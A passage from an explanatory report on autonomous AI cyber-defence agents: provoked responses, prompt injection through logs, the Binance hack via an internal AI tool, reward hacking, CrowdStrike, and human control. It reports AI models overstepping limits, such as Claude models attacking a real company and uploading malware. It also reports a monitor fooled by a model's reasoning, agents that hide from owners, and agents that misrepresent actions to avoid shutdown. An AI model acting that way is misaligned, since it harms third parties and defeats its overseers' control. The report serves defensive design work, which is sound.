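### Provoking the agent into blocking its own side

An attacker may want to trigger the agent's response because the response itself can do damage. If the agent isolates any computer that shows signs of attack, an intruder can fake those signs on a computer that the organisation needs. The agent then isolates that computer, using privileges that the intruder may not have.

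In the trial by Nyberg and colleagues on the 37-machine network, the total loss was more than four times as high with the RL agent trained without noise as with no defence, even though the guided attacker was not trying to provoke the agent. Simulated employees caused some of that loss, but an attacker who deliberately triggered alerts on the most valuable machines might cause much more.

Even a mild response can cause serious disruption if an attacker can trigger it repeatedly. The fan controller in the Army experiment was offline for 20 seconds whenever the bonware replaced its software, so three well-timed false alarms a minute would keep it offline permanently. If the agent replaced the software at most once every ten minutes, the controller would be offline only about 3% of the time. But an attacker who knew the limit could trigger one replacement and then infect the controller, and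 the agent couldn't replace the software again for nearly ten minutes.

Attackers hired by DARPA could not provoke ClearView into installing a needless patch. Its monitors reacted to events, such as illegal jumps to other code, that are hard to fake without carrying out most of a real attack. An agent that acts on weaker signs, such as unusual traffic, is easier to provoke. It is also more likely to detect an attack early, so instead of ignoring weak signs, designers can let them trigger closer monitoring and require stronger signs for isolation.

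### The Binance theft

In October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance after using one of the company's own AI tools to reach more of its computers. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the company's incident report.

The attack began in June, when an engineer downloaded a compromised developer tool. Binance found the malware and gave him a new computer and credentials, but by then the attackers knew who his colleagues were. In September, they approached another engineer with a fake job offer and got him to download a coding test that contained malware. On 20 October, they used the compromised computer and the internal AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that authorises payments from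 Binance's wallets. They emptied five wallets of one currency within four minutes, then moved on to others.

The attackers did not need to bring a tool of their own because the AI tool already inside the company had access they wanted. They also got the company's own payment service to make the payments. Binance's *Security Incident Update* reports that its initial investigation found no evidence that the private keys to any wallet had leaked. An intruder could abuse a built-in agent with administrator rights in the same way, probably with wider powers.

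The differences are also large. These accounts describe a workplace tool, and nothing in them suggests that it was defending anything or responding on its own authority to attacks. It is unclear whether the attackers misled the AI or merely used the engineer's normal access to it, and only misleading it would be an attack on its judgement. People also planned the operation over five months, and the target was an office network whose staff had already caught one intrusion.

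Ori Segal, head of the security company Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the victim's AI was the only new element in the hack. He lists the other steps, including an overly broad permission to deploy software, and says "none of it required a model". The case is therefore good evidence that attackers will use a trusted internal AI when they find one, but weak evidence of how well a purpose-built defender would resist them. It also does not show that the theft would have failed without the AI tool.

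### Protections and their limits

Placing the agent in a hypervisor or on a separate processor makes it much harder for malware on the main computer to stop or alter the agent. This is the best protection against an attacker disabling the agent, but it does little to prevent deception, because an attacker who cannot reach the agent's memory can still write the log entries it reads.

Integrity checks compare the agent's software with a trusted record, which must be kept where the malware cannot change it. They can reveal a replaced file or an altered rule. They would not reveal prompt injection, because an LLM that follows instructions planted in a log entry has the same code and parameters as before. If an agent learns during a mission, its parameters change legitimately, so a simple comparison cannot distinguish learning from tampering. Owners could freeze the parameters between overhauls,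 but the agent would then adapt more slowly.

Independent sensors make the agent harder to deceive if the attacker has to falsify each one separately. A temperature sensor wired directly to the agent is more useful than a second program that reads the same CAN messages. Physical sensors can still react late, and they miss malware that only copies data.

At the NATO group's Prague workshop, Kott and colleagues suggested running several versions of an agent, such as three that decide each action by majority vote. Suppose an attacker can mislead any one version with probability *q*, and that the versions fail independently. The attacker wins the vote with probability

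3*q*²(1 − *q*) + *q*³

If *q* is 10%, the chance that the attacker misleads a majority of the three versions is 2.8%, so voting helps a lot. At the 30% that *LogJack* measured for Llama 3.3 70B, it is still 21.6%. At the 65.1% from the tests on industrial documents, it rises to 72%, because voting makes matters worse once the attacker can mislead each version more than half the time. These figures assume that the versions fail independently, but three copies of the same LLM would not, since text that deceives one will often deceive the others.

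The most direct way to protect an LLM is to keep hostile text away from the component that decides. Martinez and colleagues do this thoroughly. A fixed program turns the defender's data into lists of compromised, newly compromised and clean computers, and the LLM receives those lists instead of raw logs. The LLM gives advice only during training, so a log entry written during a real attack cannot reach it. This also means the deployed agent cannot use an LLM to interpret unfamiliar kinds of log entry.

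A compromise is to have an LLM with no power to act read the logs and pass only a few fixed fields, such as a computer's name and a level of suspicion, to a separate component that chooses the action. This prevents injected commands from reaching that component, but an attacker can still make the LLM report a false level of suspicion. The results in *Poisoning the Watchtower* also suggest that the LLM should classify events rather than write free-text summaries, which were the easiest output to corrupt.

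Agents that work together need to authenticate one another, or malware could send them orders. A valid signature shows that the sender has the right key, but an intruder who controls a friendly agent may have that key too. The message from Blue-23 had an invalid signature and so lacked even that evidence, and Blue-17 would have done better to discard it and look for other evidence. Xu and colleagues find that research on attacks that spread between LLM agents is still largely exploratory, so owners should be cautious about letting one agent's conclusions trigger another's actions.

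Since any of these protections may fail, designers also need to limit what a captured agent could do. Kott and colleagues suggest physically separating weapons from the part of the system that the agent controls, so that a rogue agent could not fire them.

### Hiding from malware but not from owners

The NATO group wants the agent to hide as well as resist attack. Release 2.0 requires it to operate persistently and stealthily on the platform, use covert communications where it can, and protect itself. This makes sense when malware will try to destroy any defender it finds.

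The same qualities make the agent harder to manage. Malware with full control of a computer can use the same inspection tools as the owner, so an agent disguised well enough to evade the malware may also evade the owner's checks. Other security software may mistake the agent for malware because it is a hidden program with high privileges that resists removal. If an attacker took over the agent, its camouflage would protect the attacker.

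The designers respond that the agent should hide only from the enemy. A human controller or automated command node must be able to observe the agent, direct it, change its actions and even update its software. On request, the agent must also report data that the controller can use to judge whether the agent is trustworthy.

Cryptography makes part of this answer workable. An agent could reply only to messages that carried the owner's key, so malware that probed for it would get no response. Malware that watched the computer closely might still notice the agent's replies to its owner. The larger problem is that the controller has to reach the agent. Release 2.0 accepts that remote control will often be impossible, and the agent is meant for those times. During a mission, the owner may therefore be unable to inspect the agent at the time when an intruder is most likely to be attacking it.

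The trustworthiness report is even weaker if the agent produces it alone, because a captured agent could send a false one. Something outside the agent has to verify the report. A security chip could verify the software loaded at startup, but not changes made while the agent was running. Release 2.0 leaves the agent's own security monitoring to later work, so this part of the answer is required but not yet designed.

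Removing an agent is harder than inspecting it, and the architecture's list of selected requirements does not mention removal. An agent built to preserve itself should reject a forged shutdown order, which malware could send, but the same rule would make it reject a genuine order from an owner who had lost the key. Engineers could erase the vehicle's storage in a workshop, but that would not remove a copy on another device. The agent may have made that copy while it was out of contact, in which case the owner would have no record of it. Any design that allows copying therefore needs either an expiry date on each copy or a log of copies that the device sends as soon as contact returns.

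Separate hardware eases the conflict better than disguise does. If malware on the main computer cannot read the agent's memory, the agent has less need for camouflage, and engineers can inspect, update or erase it through a physical port that the main computer cannot use. Malware may still infer the agent's presence from its actions, but this is less useful if the malware cannot reach the agent. The port also needs protection. In the NATO group's vehicle scenario, the malware arrived on maintenance equipment, so the agent would have to authenticate the equipment and verify any software it supplied, even when the engineer using it was genuine.

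## Harm caused by the agent's own errors

A built-in agent can do damage even when nobody is attacking it. Release 2.0 says that the agent may "break" a friendly computer, disable important software or corrupt data. The NATO group would weigh that risk against the death or destruction an enemy could cause if the agent did nothing. In an office, inaction usually does far less harm than in combat, so the same error rate is harder to accept.

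### Four sources of error

The examples in this table concern an agent that protects a hospital's computers.

| Source of harm | Example | What would have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnosis | The agent mistakes an overnight backup for data theft and disconnects a healthy server | Better detection |
| Right diagnosis, damaging remedy | The server does contain malware, but it also checks passwords, so disconnecting it locks out every doctor | Knowledge of what depends on the server |
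| Wrong objective | The agent loses points only for infected computers, so it keeps healthy ones offline | A score that also counts lost work |
| Defect in the agent or its update | A faulty update crashes the agent and every computer it runs on | Better testing and a gradual release |

Each error would look much the same to the staff, because a computer they need would stop working. But fixing one source of error does little to prevent the others. Better detection would prevent only the mistake about the backup, and it might make the password failure more likely, because an agent that is surer of its diagnosis will act sooner.

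Kott wants the agent to anticipate the consequences of its actions so that its remedies don't cause damage. This is difficult even for simple actions. In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described an example from a security test. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gave its target machine a network address that clashed with another machine's. The target became unreachable, and the model could not reconnect by other permitted means. It recognised the problem and tried to abandon the task, but a setup error had disabled the command to do that. The model was playing an attacker, but a defending agent that changed network settings could cut itself off from a computer in the same way.

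### An objective that rewards the wrong thing

Suppose an RL agent loses 5 points whenever a computer becomes infected and nothing when it takes one offline. If an online computer has a 2% chance of infection each hour, the agent loses an average of 0.1 points for every hour the computer is online and none while it is offline. The agent can get a perfect score by disconnecting all the computers and never reconnecting them. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* calls this reward hacking, which means collecting reward without learning a valid way to defend anything.

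A penalty for lost work solves the problem only if it is about the right size. With a penalty of 0.05 points for each hour offline, the agent would still disconnect every computer. With a penalty of 0.2, it would leave them online in normal times. But if an attack raised the chance of infection to 10% an hour, each hour online would lose the agent 0.5 points on average, and it would disconnect them all even with the 0.2 penalty. That may be right for the canteen's computers but terrible for intensive care, so different computers need different penalties.

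Researchers' scoring schemes contain similar compromises. According to *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a defender in CybORG loses 0.1 points per turn for each ordinary computer on which the attacker has administrator rights, and 1 point for each server. It also loses 1 point for restoring any device, whether a receptionist's computer or a server on which the whole company depends. Restoring an ordinary computer is therefore worthwhile only if the attacker would otherwise keep it for more than ten turns or use it to reach something more valuable.

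*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence* (2019) accounts for lost service more directly. Its reward depends on how many nodes (connected devices) the critical server can no longer reach and how many the attacker has newly compromised, so an agent cannot get a perfect score by disconnecting everything. But it still weights all nodes equally.

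Even when its reward includes the harm done by disruption, an agent may learn the wrong behaviour. Martinez and colleagues note that when crude agents cannot easily trace penalties to their own actions, they either hesitate while an attacker spreads or blindly disrupt critical services.

Changing the rewards used to train a defence agent can change how it defends, even if the attack stays the same. *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025) describes using an LLM to propose new rewards for the Cyberwheel simulator, where the attacker follows fixed rules. The paper explains that high penalties for the attacker's actions could lead the defender to set up more decoys, while low penalties might lead it to treat the same actions as unimportant. If an agent overreacts, its owner should therefore check its rewards as well as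 its detectors.

*Building Better Environments* recommends rewarding only a few events that closely match the real goal, because detailed scoring schemes impose arbitrary trade-offs. However, an agent learns slowly if it rarely receives a reward. Designers also have to choose the right events, because simplicity alone is not enough. A simpler scheme would not have helped the hospital, whose scheme already counted only infections.

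### The CrowdStrike failure

On 19 July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world, in the best-documented case of a defender harming the systems it protects. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) puts the number at about 8.5 million, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The affected computers included some at airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency services. CIO Dive reports that Fortune 500 companies alone lost more than $5 billion.

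The software was the Falcon sensor, which runs on each customer's computer and can block malicious programs without human approval. Part of it is a driver in the Windows kernel, where a serious error crashes the whole computer. The driver loads early in startup so that it can catch malware that starts before ordinary programs.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains what went wrong. The company changed the sensor's code fairly rarely but also sent out small files describing new kinds of suspicious behaviour. In February 2024, it added a way to detect attacks that misuse the channels Windows programs use to exchange data. The definition for this feature listed 21 inputs, but the sensor's code supplied only 20.

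The mismatch did no harm for five months because every detection rule that used the feature accepted any value for the 21st input, so the sensor never had to look it up. On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out a rule that required a particular value. When the sensor tried to read the 21st item in a list of 20, it read memory outside the list and crashed Windows.

CrowdStrike had tested the feature, but its 12 automated test cases accepted any value for the 21st input. Before release, a separate program called the Content Validator checked the new rule against the definition, which listed 21 inputs, and passed it. CrowdStrike did not run each new rule in the sensor before sending it out. Doing so would probably have revealed the fault immediately.

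The company also sent the file to everyone at the same time. Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at CrowdStrike, told a U.S. House hearing that the company released 10 to 12 such updates a day and had not treated them as code. Customers could choose to run an older version of the sensor's code, but this did not protect them from a faulty rule.

### Why repair was slow

CrowdStrike could not fix many of the machines by sending a corrected file, because the sensor kept crashing Windows at each restart before the file could arrive. Someone had to start each machine in safe mode, which loads only essential software, and delete the faulty file. TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers* reports that this was harder for the many companies that encrypt their disks, because the outage itself kept some of them from getting their recovery keys.

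Microsoft soon released a repair tool, but its *KB5042429* shows that staff still had to start each affected device from separate media, such as a USB drive. In *Testimony of Adam Meyers* (2024), CrowdStrike says it introduced automated repair techniques on 22 July. By 29 July, about 99% of its Windows sensors were back online. This ten-day recovery depended on large numbers of people with physical access to the machines, and an unmanned vehicle on a mission would have nobody on hand to repair it.

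### What the companies changed

CrowdStrike corrected the number of inputs and made the sensor check the length of the list before reading from it. It now tests every input with specific values and runs each new rule internally before release. It then releases updates in stages, watching at each stage for crashes, slow performance or a jump in false alarms. Customers can receive updates early, wait, or refuse them. Meyers acknowledged that customers who delay an update also go without the latest information about threats.

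Microsoft now requires gradual release for all security products in its partner programme and has developed Quick Machine Recovery, which can repair computers remotely after a widespread failure. It has also given security companies a platform for doing more of their work outside the kernel. Microsoft's *What's next* announced the platform's general release on 17 November 2026. A security product can use it to monitor files and processes and block harmful activity while running as an ordinary program. Windows has ways to recover if the product causes a problem during startup. CrowdStrike plans to support the platform in early 2027 but says it will add to Falcon's kernel-level protection, so the kernel driver will remain for now.

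Security companies have reasons to stay in the kernel. Experts told CIO Dive in March 2026 that a program outside it is slower, may learn of a malicious process too late, and is easier for malware to disable. The new platform's blocking functions may deal with some of these objections, but they probably won't make the program harder for malware to disable.

The main remedies were not new. Representative Eric Swalwell told the House hearing that a faulty update from Symantec, another security company, had crashed Windows computers in 2007. Symantec responded by releasing updates gradually, adding automatic rollback and moving code out of the kernel. In 2024, CrowdStrike was still sending some of its updates to every customer at once.

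### What the failure says about AI agents

The CrowdStrike failure was a fault in conventional software. CrowdStrike says that the faulty rule was separate from the AI models in its sensor, and Meyers told the House hearing that AI had not decided to release the rule. Because the sensor did not misjudge an attack or choose a bad response, the case provides no evidence about how often an AI agent would make poor decisions.

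It does show how much damage a privileged defender can do through an ordinary mistake, and an AI agent with the same privileges could fail in the same way. The agent's owner should be as careful with data as with code, because an LLM agent's instructions, lists of trusted programs and model parameters are all data, and changing any of them can change what the agent does. If the agent runs in the kernel, the owner also needs a way to start the computer without it.

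Gradual release would probably work less well for an AI agent than for Falcon. The faulty rule crashed computers almost as soon as they received it, so a small first group would have revealed the problem. A bad change to an agent's judgement might have no effect until the agent faced an attack. If one computer in 1,000 is attacked each day, there is only a 39% chance that any computer in a test group of 500 will be attacked on a given day, so the owner would need to stage attacks on the group as well as watch for crashes.

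### Mistaking the boundary

Release 2.0 bans destructive actions outside the agent's own computer, but the ban works only if the agent can correctly identify what is on that computer. A folder that appears to be on the local disk may be on a server that 200 people share, so an agent that deletes an infected file there deletes it for all of them.

Recent incidents with AI models provide evidence about this kind of error. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reported that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. The company's September assessment added a fourth incident, the one in which Claude Opus 4.6 made its target unreachable. In each test, the model had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions did not specify which systems the model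 was allowed to attack, and they stated that there was no internet access when a setup error had left the connection open.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional target's. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, it took about 1,800 actions against the intended target before it found the real company's website. It then downloaded user records and deleted an account. It had identified the company as real but treated the site as part of the exercise because the site was reachable and had the right name.

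Anthropic replayed parts of this run with extra information added. The table shows how often the model then acted against the real site, including cases where it only read from the site.

| Information added | Replays in which the model acted against the site |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the business had existed for years | 67% |
| A notice on the system saying that access was not permitted | 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
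| A forceful note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, because the model already believed it was. It had hardly considered whether it had permission, and questioned this in only 1.5% of the replays.

Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public store of Python software, and 15 real systems installed it. The model kept describing its surroundings as a simulation, despite considerable evidence that they were real. When Anthropic replayed the episode with stronger evidence, the model mostly carried on and stopped only when the proof was unambiguous.

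Anthropic at first called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. In September it revised that view, also blaming biased reasoning and recklessness. It said too that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. Anyone investigating a defending agent's mistake therefore can't assume that the reasons in the agent's log are the ones that led to its action.

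A model can get outside its boundary even without an open connection. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test by AISI in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

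All of these incidents happened in tests of attacking ability. Anthropic's models were ordered to break in and ran without the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks. The incidents therefore do not show that an agent ordered to defend one computer would attack its neighbours, and their rates do not estimate how often defensive agents would cause harm. Newer models also behave better, though not reliably. In a simulated version designed to provoke harmful actions, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1.

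The incidents show that a capable model can treat a system as within its remit because the system is reachable and has a familiar name. A defending agent could make the same inference about a supplier's server that appears on its network as "backup-2". In at least three of the four incidents, the model went outside the exercise after failing to complete its task inside it. A defending agent might be in a similar position if malware kept returning from a neighbouring machine that the agent had no right to touch.

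### When defenders interact

Two agents can cause harm together even when each works properly. Suppose one agent disconnects a suspicious server, and another, whose job is to keep services running, detects the outage and reconnects it. The first agent then disconnects it again. Users keep losing access to the server, and the malware regains its connection each time the server comes back. Kott wants a protocol to prevent this kind of interference between an on-board agent and a remote centre, but he does not measure how often it would happen.

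Two test results come close to a conflict between independent defending agents. A system in the Cyber Grand Challenge discarded its own good patches, and simulated employees switched computers back on after Nyberg and colleagues' agent had shut them down. Neither case involved two independent defending agents, so the results show that the problem is real but not how common it would be between such agents.

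Agents can also mislead each other through what they leave behind. During its attack, Claude Opus 4.7 found that others had already been in the company's system and created users with names such as "ctf@example.com". Anthropic suspects that other AI instances created these users. CTF stands for "capture the flag", the kind of exercise the model was doing, and the model later reasoned that the exercise's creator must have added a user to the database. Similarly, a defending agent might mistake another agent's decoy files for an intruder's tools.

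One agent's mistaken reasoning can also mislead an agent meant to check it. Anthropic tested whether an AI monitor would have caught the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged about 50% of the model's actions when it couldn't read the model's reasoning, but only about 1% when it could, because it accepted the claim that everything was simulated.

Identical agents in a fleet can also all make the same mistake at once. Suppose each of 1,000 delivery vans carries an agent that has a 1% chance of wrongly stopping the van on a given day. If the mistakes are independent, about ten vans stop each day and the company can send out replacements. If the mistake depends on something all the vans share, such as an unusual satellite signal, all 1,000 stop together on about one day in 100 and none stop on the other days. The average is ten vans a day in both cases, but the company would not have enough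 spare vans to replace the whole fleet.

The CrowdStrike failure is the clearest measured case of one defect repeated across many machines. Errors of judgement can repeat too. In each of the four Opus 4.7 runs, the model mistook the same real company for its target. At the NATO group's Prague workshop, Kott and colleagues predicted that autonomous agents would probably introduce "whole new classes of errors" into critical systems, whose existing procedures limit human mistakes. Many of those procedures rely on a second person noticing what the first has missed, which a second copy of the same agent is much less likely to do.

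## Limits on the agent's authority and the role of people

A second copy of an agent is a poor check on the first, so either separate technology or a person has to limit the damage a mistake can do.

Instructions are a weak limit on the agent. In Anthropic's replays, a forceful note from the operator kept the model away from the real company's site every time, but a notice on the system did not. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), from the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes alliance (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States), warns that LLM agents may bypass their instructions to achieve a goal. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the NCSC advised organisations in August not to rely solely on the safeguards inside a model. The main limits should therefore be built into software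 or hardware that the agent cannot change.

### Rules the agent cannot change

One rule of engagement for the hospital's agent might be "isolate an office computer, on the administrative network only, when two independent detectors agree". Designers usually enforce such rules by listing the permitted actions and blocking all others. A list of forbidden actions is less safe because designers would have to foresee every harmful thing the agent might try.

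The list works best when it matches what the agent can technically do. An agent without the password to the backup store cannot delete the backups, even if it decides that it should. The NATO design gives the agent administrator privileges, so engineers would have to divide those privileges among small helper programs, each of which performs one kind of action on request. The Five Eyes agencies add that an agent should never be able to widen its own privileges, and that the system should check permissions at every request. If it checks only at startup, an intruder can exploit a permission that is no longer appropriate.

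The rules also need a cap on the total number of actions, because a list covers each action separately. Isolating one ward computer may be reasonable, but isolating all twelve would close the ward. A cap on how many of the delivery vans may stop at once would work only while the vans can communicate.

### A simple monitor over a complex agent

Some actions are safe at one moment and dangerous at another, which a fixed list cannot express. Engineers deal with this through runtime assurance. A complex controller does the work, a simple monitor checks each action it proposes, and a simple backup controller takes over when the monitor refuses. The monitor allows action *a* in state *s* only if

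*N*(*s*, *a*) ⊆ *R*

where *N*(*s*, *a*) is the set of states that might follow and *R* is the set of states from which the backup can keep the system safe. The NATO planner's function *f*_w also predicts which states might follow. The monitor needs its own, simpler prediction, or it would repeat the planner's mistakes.

Suppose the agent in the Army's truck proposes to replace the fan controller's software, which takes 20 seconds and stops the fan during that time. If the coolant warms by at most 0.5°C a second without the fan, and the engine is safe up to 110°C, the monitor should allow the replacement only when the coolant is at 100°C or below. The monitor has to decide before the work starts, because an interrupted replacement could leave the controller with no software. If the coolant is hotter than 100°C, the backup keeps the fan running and the agent has to wait.

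A monitor like this is small enough for engineers to test exhaustively or verify by mathematical proof, which nobody can do for a large neural network. The result holds whatever the agent has learned. In reinforcement learning, the same idea is called shielding. The shield removes unsafe actions from the agent's options before it chooses, or replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one. Engineers can also use the shield during training, so the agent doesn't have to make a dangerous mistake to learn from it.

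The proof holds only if its assumptions are true. If malware falsifies the temperature reading, the monitor will approve a replacement that overheats the engine. Safety is also much easier to define for an engine than for a network. A monitor can count offline servers, but it cannot detect whether a server is infected, which is part of the reason for using a complex agent. Runtime assurance is therefore better at protecting physical functions and minimum levels of service than at checking whether the agent has identified the right culprit.

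### PocketAgents: checking a report before acting on it

In *PocketAgents*, Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior (2026) tested a check for LLM agents. They treat the LLM as untrusted. It can search a limited set of records and write a report, but separate software decides whether to carry out the report's request.

Each agent consists of three files: a prompt that explains how to investigate, a description of the local network, and a manifest. The manifest lists the actions the agent may request and the fields its report must contain, and limits how many searches it can make. The design has three checks:

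1. The report must have the right form, including a field that confirms or denies an attack.
2. The requested action must be in the manifest.
3. The target must appear in the records that the agent's searches returned.

The prototype enforces the first two checks before acting. The researchers applied the third only afterwards, from the recorded searches.

They tested two agents against a simulated ransomware attack on a small company network. One looked for command-and-control traffic, which connects malware to the attacker's server, and the other looked for stolen data leaving the network. Each agent could request only a network block. Half of the 36 planned trials never reached an agent because the model providers rejected the requests, mostly for using outdated model names. The other 18 ended as follows.

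| Agent and model | Attack contained | No valid report | Valid report, no action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command and control, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Command and control, GPT-4o-mini | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Command and control, GPT-5.2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Data theft, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Data theft, GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Data theft, GPT-5.2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 13 | 4 | 1 |

In the 13 successful trials, the block came 26 to 76 seconds after the agent received its first prompt. The attacker infected only one computer and stole nothing. In the other five trials, the attacker infected seven computers and took four files.

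All four invalid cases lacked a final report. In three of them, GPT-4o-mini wrote its analysis in ordinary prose instead. In the fourth, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote eight reports during the investigation but left the report out of its last reply. The software could have used the eighth report, but it might then have acted on a conclusion the model had since abandoned. Newer models would probably follow the format more reliably.

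The check stops the system from turning loose prose into a network change, and it would refuse an action outside the manifest. But no model requested a forbidden action, so the trials did not test that refusal. They also included no comparison without the check. The trials therefore show that an agent can defend a network through such a check, but not that the check prevented any harm. In the four invalid cases the system did nothing and the attack succeeded, so a built-in agent would need a fallback, such as a second request for a report or a simple fixed rule.

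Checks of this kind cannot catch a well-formed request for an action that is permitted but wrong. In one trial, the same outside address carried both the attacker's traffic, on port 8888, and the defenders' own monitoring data, on port 9200. A port number distinguishes the services at one address. GPT-5.2 correctly blocked port 8888, but a report that named port 9200 would have passed all three checks and cut off the monitoring.

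An attacker could also plant suspicious traffic to a healthy server, making that server look like a legitimate target in the agent's records. Barbieri and colleagues accept that a planted log entry could mislead the model, and rely on the manifest to limit the damage. How well that works depends on what the manifest allows, since blocking a shared service can be very disruptive. All 13 blocks hit the attacker's server, but every trial contained an attack, so a false-alarm rate can't be calculated from the results.

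### Actions that expire and a way to stop

PocketAgents does not yet support blocks that expire, which would limit the harm from mistakes that pass every check. If an agent wrongly blocked a hospital's connection to its laboratory at 2 a.m. and staff noticed at 8, a permanent block would interrupt service for six hours, while a block that expired after 15 minutes would interrupt it only until 2:15. The agent would need to be able to renew the block if it found fresh evidence, because otherwise an intruder could wait for the block to expire. The number of renewals also needs a limit, or an agent that kept making the same mistake could keep the laboratory offline all night.

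Reversible actions help in a similar way, provided the agent records the previous settings first. However, reversing an action does not undo all its consequences. For example, reconnecting the laboratory restores the service, but the patient whose surgeon postponed an operation has still had to wait.

The owner also needs a way to stop the agent. According to Mascellino, the NCSC wants organisations to be able to halt an agent immediately, if necessary by cutting its access to the network and to the computers that run its model. Cutting this access would stop an agent whose LLM runs in a data centre, but an agent with its model on board would keep running, so it needs a physical switch or a separate processor that can remove its power or its privileges.

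The stop control must work without the agent's cooperation. The Five Eyes agencies warn that an AI agent may misrepresent what it is doing to avoid being shut down, and an agent that hides from malware may also be hard for its owner to reach. The control also needs protection, since malware could use it to shut down the agent. Stopping the agent does not undo what it has already done. Temporary blocks would expire on their own, but a half-finished software replacement would need another program to complete or reverse it.

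### In, on and out of the loop

There are three common arrangements between a person and an agent. With a human in the loop, the agent proposes an action and waits for approval. With a human on the loop, the agent acts while a person watches and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, the agent acts without anyone supervising it at the time. An agent on a vehicle that has lost contact is in this third arrangement, even if the vehicle's owner intended another. Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, reports that the NCSC uses these terms, although his summary puts step-by-step approval under "on the loop".

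The earlier threshold formula can be extended to show when approval is worth waiting for. As before, *p* is the probability of an attack, *C* the cost of acting on a false alarm and *L* the loss that prompt action averts. Let *D* be the extra loss if a real attack continues while the agent waits. Acting at once gains *pL* − (1 − *p*)*C* on average. Asking a person who always answers correctly gains *p*(*L* − *D*). Asking is therefore better when

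*p* < *C* / (*C* + *D*)

This example uses the earlier figures and assumes that waiting for an answer during a real attack does 300 units of harm. Restarting a healthy server does only 10 units of harm, so the agent should ask first only if the probability of an attack is below about 3%. Shutting down a healthy battle management system does 400 units of harm, so the agent should ask first if the probability is below 57%. After the failed integrity check, the probability was 29%, so the agent should restart a server immediately but ask before shutting down the battle management system.

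People also make mistakes. If the person approves 20% of the false alarms and rejects 20% of the real attacks, asking about the shutdown gains 0.29 × 0.8 × 190 and loses 0.71 × 0.2 × 400, a net loss of about 13 units. Leaving the system running without asking anyone would be better. Asking is worthwhile only if the person is wrong less than about 16% of the time. Whether people should supervise the agent in real time depends heavily on how quickly and how well they decide.

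### The argument against intervening in real time

Kott, who developed the argument with Ligo and Linkov, calls human supervision the natural reaction to a risky machine but thinks it is unlikely to help. He compares the supervisor to a passenger in a self-driving car that meets a pedestrian in the middle of the street. The passenger could take the controls, but has probably driven less since buying the car and is less alert than the system, so it is safer not to interfere. He thinks people are at an even greater disadvantage in cyber defence, because cars were at least designed for human drivers, whereas the volume of data and the speed of events in a computer far exceed what a person can follow.

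He wants people to influence the agent earlier. Designers choose its goals, how it makes decisions and the examples it learns from. They write rules that restrict its actions, then test its behaviour before release. Once the agent is in service, supervisors can study what it has done and adjust its goals or constraints without rushing. The introduction to his book compares the agent to a robot that has to be given a chain saw, and on this view people should decide where the robot may cut before it starts the saw.

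The argument is convincing for a car at speed but weaker for attacks that take hours or days. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest successful attack on Zero Energy took more than five hours, and the Binance hackers waited nine days between taking over the developers' systems and stealing the money. In both cases a person would have had time to check an agent's proposal.

The analogy also assumes that the machine drives better than the person, but tests have not shown that agents defend networks better than people do. On the 37-machine network, the human defenders did better than every agent. They ran the defence themselves, which is easier than correcting an agent halfway through its plan, but the result is still evidence against the idea that events in a network are generally too fast for people.

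People may also know things the agent does not, for example, that engineers are replacing a server tonight. Kott would still let the agent contact a human controller in exceptional cases where safety requires it, and in his book, operators are expected to approve or modify actions when conditions permit. His objection is best read as a warning against sudden interference during fast events, when the person has no time to understand what the agent is doing.

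### The case for keeping people in control

Government agencies base their advice on the harm an agent might do. The Five Eyes guidance, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency announced on 1 May 2026 (CISA, 2026), recommends using LLM agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and extending their independence in stages. It advises organisations to put reversibility and risk containment ahead of efficiency until testing methods improve.

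Under the guidance, the system's designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need approval. A person should approve high-impact actions, such as resetting a system or deleting important records. Requests to delete logs should also wait for human review. The guidance illustrates the risk with an example in which a company gives an agent wide access so that it can install security patches. An insider asks the agent to apply a patch and also "clean up the firewall logs", and it deletes them, along with the evidence they held, because its permissions allow it.

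The guidance covers all kinds of LLM agents, including those that approve purchases or answer customers, and most of them lose little by waiting for a person. Read literally, it would rule out most built-in agents, which need high privileges on critical systems. Its advice to stop and refer uncertain situations to a person would also leave an isolated vehicle undefended. The agencies concede that agents can act faster than people can monitor them, which is close to Kott's point.

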